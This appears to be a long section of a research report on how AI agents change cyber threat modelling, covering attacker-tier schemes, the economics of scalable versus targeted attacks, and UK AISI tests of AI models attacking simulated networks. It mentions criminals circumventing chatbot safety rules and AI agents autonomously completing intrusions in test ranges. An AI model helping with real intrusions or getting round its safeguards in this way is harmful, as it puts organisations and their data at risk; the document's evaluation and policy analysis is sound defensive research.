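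They also tend to assume that the method of an attack reveals the type of attacker. The Defense Science Board assigned Flame, an espionage virus disclosed in 2012, to Tier IV because software so complex had most likely required a well-funded professional team. This inference works only if there is no cheaper way to get the same software. The board itself warned that capable attackers "hide" among the lower tiers, that states may hire proxies, and that weak attackers can pick up sophisticated tools once somebody exposes them, as later happened with EternalBlue.

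Two hypothetical attackers challenge both assumptions further. The first is a student with no security training who spends $200 on access to a strong AI agent and tells it to break into a particular company. Over a weekend, the agent finds a previously unknown flaw in the company's remote-access software, writes an exploit and gets in.

Under the 2013 scheme, the student belongs in Tier I because she relied on something else for the code, its delivery and the plan. But Tier I attackers use known exploits, and hers was new, which points to Tier III. On RAND's scale, her operation is OC1 because it took one person, a weekend and $200. But the scale also considers how much human effort an operation is comparable to. Ablon and Bogart estimated that finding a flaw and writing an exploit by hand took about 37 working days and $30,000 of labour, which falls between OC2 and OC3. In STIX, she is an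 "individual" whose sophistication is "none" or "minimal", although an attacker rated "none" is supposed to be incapable of a targeted attack. An analyst who saw only her exploit would probably rate her sophistication as "expert".

The second attacker is an intelligence service with hundreds of hackers that wants to read a trade ministry's email. Two of its operators send an official a deceptive message, use a public exploit on an unpatched server and finish in three weeks. The service belongs in Tier V or VI, but its attack looks like Tier I or II. On RAND's scale, the attack is OC2 if only the two operators count and OC4 if the service's infrastructure and legal protection count too. OC2 explicitly covers lower-priority attacks by capable groups, and RAND warns that an additional attack costs a state far less than building the capability did. In STIX, an analyst who knew the culprit would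 enter "strategic" for sophistication and "government" for resources. An analyst who didn't would probably enter "intermediate" for sophistication and have to guess at the resources.

The answers differ because the schemes rank different things. The tiers describe the most an attacker can do, the OC levels describe what supports a single operation, and STIX records skill and resources separately. These qualities used to occur together often enough that the differences between schemes didn't matter much. Schneier on Security describes the change as a widening gap between skill and ability. People who ran other people's hacking tools already had some ability without skill, and AI gives them much more ability.

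An investigator who had only the technical traces would rank the student above the intelligence service. How often such mistakes happen depends on how many novices there are. Suppose that 1,000 attackers each carry out one attack. Fifty are skilled teams that use a newly found exploit 20% of the time, and the other 950 are novices who do so 0.1% of the time. About 11 of the attacks then involve a new exploit, and each of these has a 91% chance of being the work of a skilled team. If AI raises the novices' rate to only 5% and the skilled teams' rate stays the same, the number of such attacks grows to about 58 and the chance falls to 17%.

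Investigators may still identify the attacker from other evidence, such as servers, working hours, choice of victims and careless mistakes. But AI can muddle some of this evidence too. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), one AI model used progress that another model had already made on the same target. In a real network, that would mix the traces of two attackers.

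### Three ways AI could change the ranking

AI raises the floor if it lets the weakest attackers do what used to require a higher tier. It multiplies output if attackers at every tier can do more of what they already did with the same number of people. It raises the ceiling if it lets the best attackers do things that nobody could do before. All three could happen at once, but they call for different defences. If the floor rises, small companies face attacks they could once ignore. A higher ceiling mostly affects organisations that already had to worry about attacks by states.

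The total number of attacks doesn't show whether low-skilled attackers have become more capable or attackers at every level have become more productive. If 100 groups each attack ten companies a year, there are 1,000 attacks. A rise to 3,000 could mean 300 groups working at the old rate or 100 groups working three times as fast. To show that low-skilled attackers have become more capable, researchers need independent evidence, from an arrest, seized messages or a controlled trial, that people who did something difficult had previously lacked the skill. If attackers had instead become more productive, each operator would have more victims at every tier, with much the same methods. A gang with a tenth of Conti's payroll and as many victims would be good evidence of higher productivity, unless it had outsourced the work.

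A rise in the highest level of attacker capability is the hardest change to observe, because the best attackers hide what they do. Showing it would require a successful attack on something that top teams had tried and failed to break, or a technique that no human had used before. Controlled tests are a more promising source of this evidence than incident reports, because testers can first record what human experts fail to do.

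Using AI to increase output could matter a great deal even for the most capable attackers. The Defense Science Board says scale is a main difference between Tiers V and VI, and that operating at scale is particularly hard in Tier VI because each operation is complex and slow. If the SolarWinds intruders exploited so few of their openings partly because they were short of operators, AI could have let them exploit many more without any new technique.

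Expert forecasts don't clearly favour any one of these effects. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares estimates from human experts with those from language models simulating experts. In these estimates, the AI available at the time increased risk most in the OC1 phishing scenario, as expected if AI raises the floor. Otherwise, how much AI helped had no clear relationship to the attacker's level. The estimators thought that AI could not yet help meaningfully with the sophisticated exploits in an OC4 attack on infrastructure, and that it might even hinder an OC5 attacker.

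Those judgements soon became outdated. Sperisen and colleagues gave AI agents the hacking challenges from an earlier RAND study. Nearly everyone in that study had failed the harder challenges, including technically trained people who had eight hours and a 2025 chatbot. By April 2026, agents running on publicly available models could solve every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. Their prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge. This is strong evidence that AI has increased what the least skilled attackers can do, at least against vulnerable systems that nobody is defending. It provides little evidence about what the most capable attackers can do with AI, because people had designed the challenges to be solvable.

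*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon, Ee et al., 2026) ranks AI systems themselves by comparing them with human attackers. It defines a class of systems that could run entire campaigns without meaningful human direction, at the level of today's top criminal or state-affiliated groups. Such a system would greatly increase the capability of less skilled attackers who could run it, and every group could multiply its output by running copies. It would not necessarily exceed the most capable attackers, since the definition only requires it to match what human groups can already do.

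### Whether to keep the tiers

The best reason to keep tiers is that they cover much more than skill. The Soviet typewriter operation relied on access to the machines at customs checkpoints, which programming ability could not have provided. OC4 and OC5 attackers can intercept communications, send people into buildings, work under a government's legal protection and wait for years. A student with a strong AI agent has none of these advantages and may soon lose interest.

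The tiers also help planners judge which responses might work. The Defense Science Board recommended blocking Tiers I and II, preparing to limit the damage from Tiers III and IV, and deterring Tiers V and VI, since no defence could fully stop them. It expected deterrence to work partly because only a few states posed top-tier threats and those states had a lot to lose. It did not think terrorists or lone attackers would be deterred. If AI gave such people even part of a top-tier capability, the policy would have a serious gap, and planners would need to know who had the capability as well as how good it was.

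Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, would replace the single scale of capability with six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. An AI agent mainly supplies the first two and some of the third, but it does not give its user more money. Zhang wants AI developers to specify the attacker they have in mind before they test a model, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. The case for this is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer that has assumed too weak an attacker cannot recall the model. The drawback is complexity, since even three levels for each attribute would produce 729 possible profiles, and planners would have to settle on a few of them.

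The alternative is to score attackers by what they do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) argues for this using data on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. Technical skill correlated only 0.28 with the rest of an account's risk score, and the number of different techniques correlated 0.27 with the score, corresponding to about 8% and 7% of the variation. One espionage group received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, a profile similar to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had an AI agent link the stages of an intrusion and decide what to do next.

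These correlations are weaker evidence against tiers than they look. The score measures how worrying a case of AI misuse is, and Guru and colleagues say that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Anthropic gives up to 35 of the 100 points for how far the model could enable the harm and how risky the interface is, so a highly skilled attacker who needed little help could score lower than a dangerous beginner. Anthropic's own model, Claude, graded each user's skill from their prompts and tool use, so skill was again inferred from behaviour. Everyone in the sample had been caught using one company's service, so the sample may contain few of the most careful attackers. That would narrow the range of skill, which tends to weaken any correlation with it.

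Scoring by behaviour still makes more sense during an incident. The pump company's three administrators need to know whether the intruder has reached the backups, and guessing at the intruder's tier could mislead them. Planners, however, must choose defences before there is any behaviour to score. They can still use RAND's levels as long as someone keeps updating the feasibility scores, which RAND says could change substantially over time. OC1 can still mean one person with several days and $1,000, even though that person can now spend it on an AI agent.

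## Economic models of which attacks are worth making

An attacker's tier describes what they can do, but attackers never attempt most of the attacks they could carry out. Around 2010, close to two billion people used the internet and many of them neglected basic precautions, yet only a small fraction of users seemed to be harmed each year. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that this was because most possible attacks would have lost money.

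### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

Herley divides attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people attacked. In a scalable attack, such as spam or a worm, doubling that number adds very little to the cost. In a non-scalable, or targeted, attack, each person takes separate effort, so doubling the number doubles the cost.

Herley's example is a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, the same money would have paid for an hour of work on each of 386 victims, at the US minimum wage. The spammer reached about 900,000 times as many people. In one experiment that Herley cites, 72% of people fell for phishing emails tailored to them, compared with 16% for generic ones. That 4.5-fold improvement is far too small to make up for the 900,000-fold difference in reach, so the targeted attacker has to go after people worth far more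 than average. That works only if a few people hold much of the value and the attacker can tell who they are.

Spammers can't simply personalise their emails either. The campaign earned $0.000008 per message, so even if personalised emails got 4.5 times the response, they would bring in less than $0.00003 extra each. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, using AI to write a 300-token email would cost $0.0003, about ten times the extra revenue. AI-written text should matter more for attacks that already justified a few cents or dollars of effort per person.

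Florêncio and Herley apply the same reasoning in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) to the idea that security is only as strong as its weakest link. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. An attacker who targets everybody therefore faces the combined effort of all the defenders, and a trick that looks easy against one person loses money on average when used against everyone.

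Even where good targets exist, someone has to find them. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014) treats this as a problem like medical screening. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 to make money, they need a clue that is 500 times as common among the good targets as among the rest. Mammograms, after decades of work, achieve a ratio of about 14.5. Clues also get much less useful as good targets get rarer. If a set of clues picks correctly 90% of the time when one target in 100 is good, it will pick correctly less than 1% of the time when one in 100,000 is. (Herley's approximation gives 0.09%, though the exact calculation gives about 0.9%.)

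*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) argues that the same problem explains why scam emails are so implausible. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence that takes up a person's time. A ridiculous story puts off nearly everyone except the people likely to pay. A scammer with an AI model to handle the correspondence could tell a more believable story and answer many more replies.

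### When an attack pays

An attack is worth making for money if

pV > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the attacker and c is the cost of an attempt. V can be much smaller than the victim's loss. One scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* has a ten-person ransomware group that makes 200 attempts a year and succeeds in 6.4% of them. Each success does $800,000 of damage but brings in only $165,000, so an attempt is worth about $10,560 to the group on average.

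The condition also gives the share of attempts that defenders must block to make attacking unprofitable. By the formula in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), that share is at least 1 − c/V, where c is the cost of an attempt and V is the value of a success. If a success is worth $10,000 and an attempt costs $1,000, blocking 90% of attempts is enough. If the cost falls to $10, defenders have to block 99.9%.

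Attackers also have fixed costs, such as developing an exploit, and they risk punishment. Let F be the fixed cost, N the number of attempts, and a the expected punishment per attempt, meaning the chance of arrest multiplied by what an arrest would cost the attacker. The condition becomes

N(pV − c − a) > F

*A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) subtracts the same two items from the attacker's payoff. In its model, better defences drive out ordinary attackers but increase a highly capable attacker's gain from finding a new way in. AI could make new ways in cheaper to find, but it may also add a fixed cost. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers pay once to adopt AI and again for each unit they use, which favours those who make many attempts.

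Attackers concentrate on popular software because developing an exploit has fixed costs. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) points out that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million users, but not a thousand times cheaper.

### If an attempt becomes a hundred times cheaper

All the numbers in this example are assumptions. There are a million possible victims, each worth at least $1,000 to an attacker. The number of victims worth at least a given amount is inversely proportional to that amount, so 100,000 are worth $10,000 or more and 10,000 are worth $100,000 or more. An attempt costs $10,000 and succeeds 2% of the time. For now, there are no fixed costs or punishments.

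An attack is then profitable only if the victim is worth more than $500,000 ($10,000 ÷ 0.02), which is true of 2,000 victims. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $100, the threshold falls to $5,000 and 200,000 victims are worth attacking, while the other 800,000 still are not.

A hundredfold saving is plausible for the part of the work that AI does. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cost less than a hundredth of what the original GPT-4 had cost at launch and was better at picking out passwords in emails. But the hundredfold rise in profitable victims depends on how value is distributed among them. The same saving would multiply the number of profitable victims by 1,000 if the number of victims fell with the 1.5th power of their value, but only by ten if it fell with the square root.

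For half of the new victims, the expected profit is less than $100 per attempt, so small costs that attackers used to ignore start to matter. Suppose each attempt carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an arrest that would cost the attacker $500,000. The expected punishment is $50 per attempt, which made hardly any difference when an attempt cost $10,000. Added to a cost of $100, it reduces the number of profitable victims from 200,000 to about 133,000. The threat of arrest therefore deters a larger share of attacks when attacks are cheap.

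### When one step still needs a person

If a person still has to do one step of every attempt, and that step made up a share s of the original cost, the total cost cannot fall by more than a factor of 1/s, however cheap the other steps become. This is the same limit as Amdahl's law in computer science, where the part of a program that is not sped up limits how much faster the whole program can run.

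The table applies this to the example, with every step except the human one becoming 100 times cheaper.

| Human share of original cost | New cost per attempt | Actual fall in cost | Largest possible fall (1/s) | Profitable victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 100-fold | No limit | 200,000 |
| 1% | $199 | 50-fold | 100-fold | About 100,500 |
| 5% | $595 | 17-fold | 20-fold | About 33,600 |
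| 20% | $2,080 | 4.8-fold | 5-fold | About 9,600 |
| 50% | $5,050 | 2-fold | 2-fold | About 4,000 |

A step that still needs a person removes most of the gain from AI, even if that step was only a twentieth of the original cost. This limit lasts only as long as the step needs a person at the old price, so it is little help in predicting the long run if AI keeps taking over more of the work.

The timing of the human step also matters. The table assumes that every attempt needs a person, but a gang negotiates a ransom only after an attempt succeeds. If negotiating takes $2,000 of someone's time, the threshold rises only from $5,000 to $7,000, and about 143,000 victims remain profitable. Human work at the start of an attack is therefore a much bigger obstacle than human work at the end, provided the gang can hire enough people.

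If a gang's negotiators can handle only 100 successful attacks a year, the price of an attack is no longer the main limit. The gang needs 5,000 attempts to keep its negotiators busy, so it will choose the 5,000 most valuable victims, all worth at least $200,000, and ignore another 195,000 that it could have attacked at a profit.

### What stays scarce, and what becomes scarce

The difficulty Herley stresses most is turning access into money. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so thieves with stolen bank passwords need "money mules", people who accept the reversible transfer and pass the money on in a form that the bank can't recover. Each mule is useful only once or twice. According to *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the resulting shortage of mules helps explain why criminals reportedly sold stolen credentials for fractions of a penny on the dollar.

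Herley wrote this before ransomware became a huge business. Victims can now pay ransoms in cryptocurrency, so gangs don't need mules to move money out of bank accounts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites an estimate by the cryptocurrency-tracking firm Chainalysis that victims worldwide paid $813 million in ransoms in 2024. Cryptocurrency therefore loosened this constraint for extortion before AI could, though the constraint still applies to bank fraud.

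Language models are making it easier to learn about a target from what it has written down. Carlini and colleagues gave language models the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. One model found about twice as many passwords as a conventional search tool, though it cost $60 to $100 to run and the tool cost $1.50. A more capable model worked out that one employee was having an affair with a colleague, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Running that model on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars in 2025. Attackers still couldn't use this method to learn what the engineers at Natanz knew but never wrote down.

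Attackers also still need infrastructure, and they need more of it as they make more attempts. Their cumulative risk of arrest rises too. If the chance of arrest is 1 in 10,000 per attempt, an attacker who makes 5,000 attempts has a 39% chance of being arrested, and one who tries all 200,000 profitable victims in the example is almost certain to be. No single attacker could therefore exploit all of those victims, and most would probably stop long before that.

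Attackers who use AI are also limited by their access to good models and to the computing power to run them. At $100 per attempt, attacking all 200,000 victims would cost $20 million, and the attacker would have to spend much of that before receiving the first ransoms. Measured costs are sometimes far lower. The prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) used about $0.70 of tokens per run, but that figure excludes the cost of servers and of collecting the ransoms.

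Criminals seem to find access to models a problem. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied cybercrime forums and chat channels using a collection of more than 100 million posts. They found an active trade in resold chatbot accounts and many users who quickly ran into usage limits. From late 2024, ways of getting around the models' safety rules usually worked for only a few days or a week. Open-weight models avoid both problems, but forum users found them slower and generally much worse. In 2026 the forums also filled up with scammers selling fake access to Anthropic's Claude, so there is evidently demand for it among criminals.

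### Whether neglected targets become profitable

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that AI agents make it profitable to attack the niche systems that attackers used to ignore. They say an agent can try thousands of targets at almost no additional cost, so a low success rate is enough to make a profit. *Ransomware 3.0* makes a similar claim about small victims.

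The profit condition supports this, but only if the cost of an attempt falls by a larger factor than its chance of success. Suppose the AI agent in the example succeeds 0.2% of the time instead of 2%. The threshold is then $50,000, and 20,000 victims are profitable, a tenth as many as with the more reliable agent but ten times as many as before AI. If success became a hundred times less likely, that would cancel the hundredfold saving, and the number of profitable victims would be the same as before AI.

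Zhuo and colleagues did not test their argument with measurements, but Carlini and colleagues ran a small test. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, for a total of $270. The model reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious, an average of $90 per serious flaw. Carlini and colleagues judged that attacking such software was probably not yet profitable. Companies with millions of users paid an average reward of only $501 for reports of this type of flaw, and a flaw that affects a few hundred people should be worth far less. The researchers also had to check all 54 reports by hand because the model could not develop working exploits for them.

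That test dates from spring 2025, and its costs are badly out of date. A year later, agents could solve all of the RAND hacking challenges for less than $20 in total. The technical work an attack requires is probably no longer the main protection for obscure software.

The strongest objection is that criminals already had more profitable victims than they could exploit. Herley's account of stolen passwords fits this, and so does the ransomware group in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The group pays about 20% of each ransom, or $2,100 per attempt, to the operator that supplies its ransomware. Paying ten people $30,000 each, roughly what a Russian security professional earns, adds $1,500 per attempt. An attempt that brings in $10,560 therefore costs about $3,600, plus some smaller expenses. If profit were the only limit, the group would recruit more people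 until that margin disappeared, so something else must be limiting it, perhaps a lack of people it can trust. AI would presumably help it attack more victims of the usual size before it turned to smaller ones. These figures are estimates, and real gangs may earn much less.

Forum evidence also supports the objection. Hughes and colleagues found little sign that AI had disrupted the technical side of cybercrime. Beginners gained little from AI coding tools and did better with ready-made scripts, which were already cheap. Since January 2026, far more forum members have used Claude for coding, but members often announce a finished AI-assisted project and then complain that they can't make money from it. Romance scammers reported a crowded market and warier victims. Cheaper attacks can therefore reduce V as well as c, because many criminals then compete for the same victims.

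But these forums mostly attract low-level criminals. Professional gangs and intelligence agencies are unlikely to discuss their methods there, and anyone who has found a profitable technique has good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers of criminal tools would have advertised real gains if there had been any. Zhuo and colleagues expect slow adoption to be temporary, since attackers have often used cheap automation before it was reliable.

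The objection is strongest for stolen passwords and hijacked computers, which criminals have had in surplus for years. It is weaker for extortion, where attacking each victim used to take days of skilled work and the victim sends the money. The claim about neglected targets is probably right for small companies that nobody had time to attack properly, and these are the most likely new targets.

### Speed, intensity and control

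Spies and saboteurs don't need to make a profit, so V for them might be a delay to an enemy's weapons programme. They still face trade-offs. Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that a state can't maximise speed, intensity and control at the same time. Speed is how quickly an operation produces an effect after it starts. Intensity combines how severely the operation affects each target with how many targets it affects. Control covers both the system the attackers have entered and the consequences of what they do there.

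The trade-offs arise because cyber operations depend on secrecy. Hackers who hurry study the target less, so they make more mistakes and are more likely to give themselves away. Affecting more systems also increases the risk of discovery, and avoiding unintended damage takes more preparation. Stuxnet combined severe effects with careful control, and Maschmeyer estimates it took five years to develop. NotPetya did enormous damage but spread uncontrolled to companies all over the world.

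Maschmeyer tested the theory on five disruptive Russian operations against Ukraine. He chose a case that should have favoured the attackers, because Russia had spies inside Ukrainian institutions, Russian technology ran many of Ukraine's industrial plants, and the main hacking group had seven years to improve. He found the trade-offs even there, which is good evidence for the theory, although one group carried out four of the five operations.

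Healey (2022) argued in Lawfare that Maschmeyer overlooked several factors in concluding that cyber operations have limited use. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that any operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trilemma, and that such operations tend to work less well the more important and urgent the goal is. An article in War on the Rocks attributes much of US Cyber Command's slowness to organisation, because the command inherited a culture of patience from the NSA. If that is right, some of the delay comes from habit and could disappear without new technology.

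The trilemma holds when everything else stays the same, but AI may change how much skilled work an agency can do in a week. An AI agent that studied a network in hours could speed up an operation without any loss of control. The conflict between scale and secrecy would be harder to escape. If each victim independently has a 1% chance of noticing an intrusion, the chance that at least one notices is about 10% with ten victims and 63% with 100. A single discovery can expose the whole operation, as happened to the SolarWinds intruders. An agency that used AI to run ten times as many intrusions would therefore have to make each one harder to notice, or it would lose its access sooner.

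## Tests of AI systems on simulated networks

Whether an attack is profitable depends on what each attempt costs and how often attempts succeed, but criminals don't publish these figures. Testers can measure both by building a target and having an AI agent attack it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, has tracked AI hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks in spring 2024, and that no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

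### How long a task AI can finish

AISI has a suite of narrow tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in one self-contained system. To put these varied tasks on one scale, AISI assigns each the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It then works out how each model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

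Those minutes measure how long the expert takes, and the model may take more or less time. AI also struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard, so a time horizon only roughly predicts success on a particular task. The 80% threshold is stricter than many attackers would need, since someone who can try again for a few dollars could accept a 20% success rate.

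AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps old and new models comparable. It knows this limit understates what the newer models can do.

AISI estimates the pace of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. At that rate, time horizons grow 5.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the earlier rate. The curve is based on only a few models, but leaving out any one of them keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. Because METR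 uses different tasks, the agreement is fairly good evidence that the trend was real.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both estimates by a wide margin in spring 2026. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Going from 16 minutes to 12 hours requires five and a half doublings, or about 26 months at the February rate. Mythos Preview came out roughly six months after Sonnet 4.5, and within the token limit it completed all six of the tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, every time. Some models of the time were better at hacking than Sonnet 4.5, so this comparison exaggerates the jump somewhat, though hardly by 20 months. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six tasks every time, and the sixth once AISI lifted the limit.

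These results put the best models at the limit of what the suite can measure. A time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, so if the rate never drops that far, the tasks can only show that the horizon is longer than they are. AISI can't calculate a horizon for these models without the token limit, but with the limit, the suite increasingly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens. Data on the longest tasks was already sparse, with six tasks and completion times from only a few experts. AISI says it is unclear whether the spring jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend, and the suite would need much longer tasks to settle the question.

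### What a bigger budget buys

AISI also worked with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive security skills, to measure the effect of raising the token limit. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt and a tool that condensed their earlier work so they could keep track of it. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that higher limits had rarely helped earlier models, because they lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, but that models released in November 2025 kept making progress. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

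AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens spent:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here a and b are constants for a given model and set of tasks, and each doubling of the token budget adds b percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. It gains 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. Gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

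A patient attacker benefits at first, because an agent doesn't burn out as Conti's staff did and the starting price is low. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. An attacker could double a $10 budget six times before a run cost as much as a day's work by the exploit developers in the RAND study, about $805. But each doubling yields no more progress than the one before, so the return per dollar falls quickly, and an attacker facing a very hard target will do better to wait for a stronger model than to keep paying for the current one.

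In AISI's illustration, 25 attempts at 2 million tokens each use the same budget as one attempt at 50 million. If the short attempts were independent and each had a 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁵), compared with 30% for the single long run. They are unlikely to be independent, though. An average of 5% can mean that the model nearly always solves a few tasks and never solves the others, and retrying doesn't help with the others. On a real network, each new attempt also gives the defender another chance to notice.

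Irregular proposes measuring the average cost per success. As the budget for each attempt grows, this cost first falls and then rises, because the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget at which the cost is lowest is the point to abandon an attempt. But attackers can find that point only by practising on something similar to the target, and few have a copy of their victim's network.

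The finding may not extend beyond hacking, since METR's results suggest that long runs don't help in the same way on some software engineering tasks. Token spending also accounts for only part of patience. Zhang points out that a patient attacker can wait for favourable conditions, and spending tokens faster doesn't make those arrive sooner.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Narrow tasks test one skill at a time, but an intrusion requires many skills used in the right order. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The first, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four connected sub-networks. The agent starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's data, groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones, including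 stealing credentials, moving between machines and taking programs apart to see how they work. AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
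| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | Up to 6 or 7 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in April 2026. GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that it completed the attack in two of ten attempts, while a later AISI post reports three. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview, which scored twice as high as the earlier one. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint to its partners, who were therefore using a stronger model under the same name. The Decoder also reported that four publicly available models had completed the range by July.

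Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with anywhere from 26% to 88%. The two Mythos scores are therefore weak evidence of a difference between the checkpoints. The rise from no complete attacks to about three in ten is more convincing because the average number of steps also rose.

A long chain also exaggerates small differences in reliability. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to get each step right 96.3% of the time to complete the chain in 30% of runs, and 98.4% of the time to complete it in 60%. Real runs are less uniform, because agents retry a step several times or get stuck at one particular place. Still, the arithmetic helps explain how, within a few months, models went from never finishing the chain to usually finishing it.

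One agent did all of this work, which Conti would have split between several teams. At this scale, an agent that completes The Last Ones removes the need to coordinate people as well as most of the labour.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It has only seven steps, but AI models took longer to master it than the first range. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure revealed little about how it would handle industrial ones. The newer checkpoint completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which is evidence against the assumption that industrial systems are too specialised for AI. It doesn't show that AI could carry out an attack like Stuxnet, which depended on unwritten knowledge, because a range has to be solvable from the network alone.

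*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern in seven older models, released between August 2024 and February 2026. On both ranges, their performance rose with the logarithm of computing effort and did not level off at the budgets tested.

Neither range had anyone defending it, and both lacked many of the security tools that companies normally run. The agents were also not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

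### Zero Energy

By July 2026, models were becoming too capable for the available tests. David Slater, a co-founder of the AI security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He thought testers were still very far from measuring whether AI could do something dangerous in a real environment.

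AISI responded with Zero Energy, a range that took five months to build and imitates the network of a fictional company with sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network's office, management and research systems have separate directories of accounts and permissions. The network also has a dedicated workstation for administrators, signs or encrypts internal traffic, and runs automated protection on its machines. The most important difference from the earlier ranges is that nobody planted a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can find an attack path by itself in a network that specialists had tried to secure.

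The agents started with a connection to the network but no account on the company's systems. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
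| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest successful run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience.

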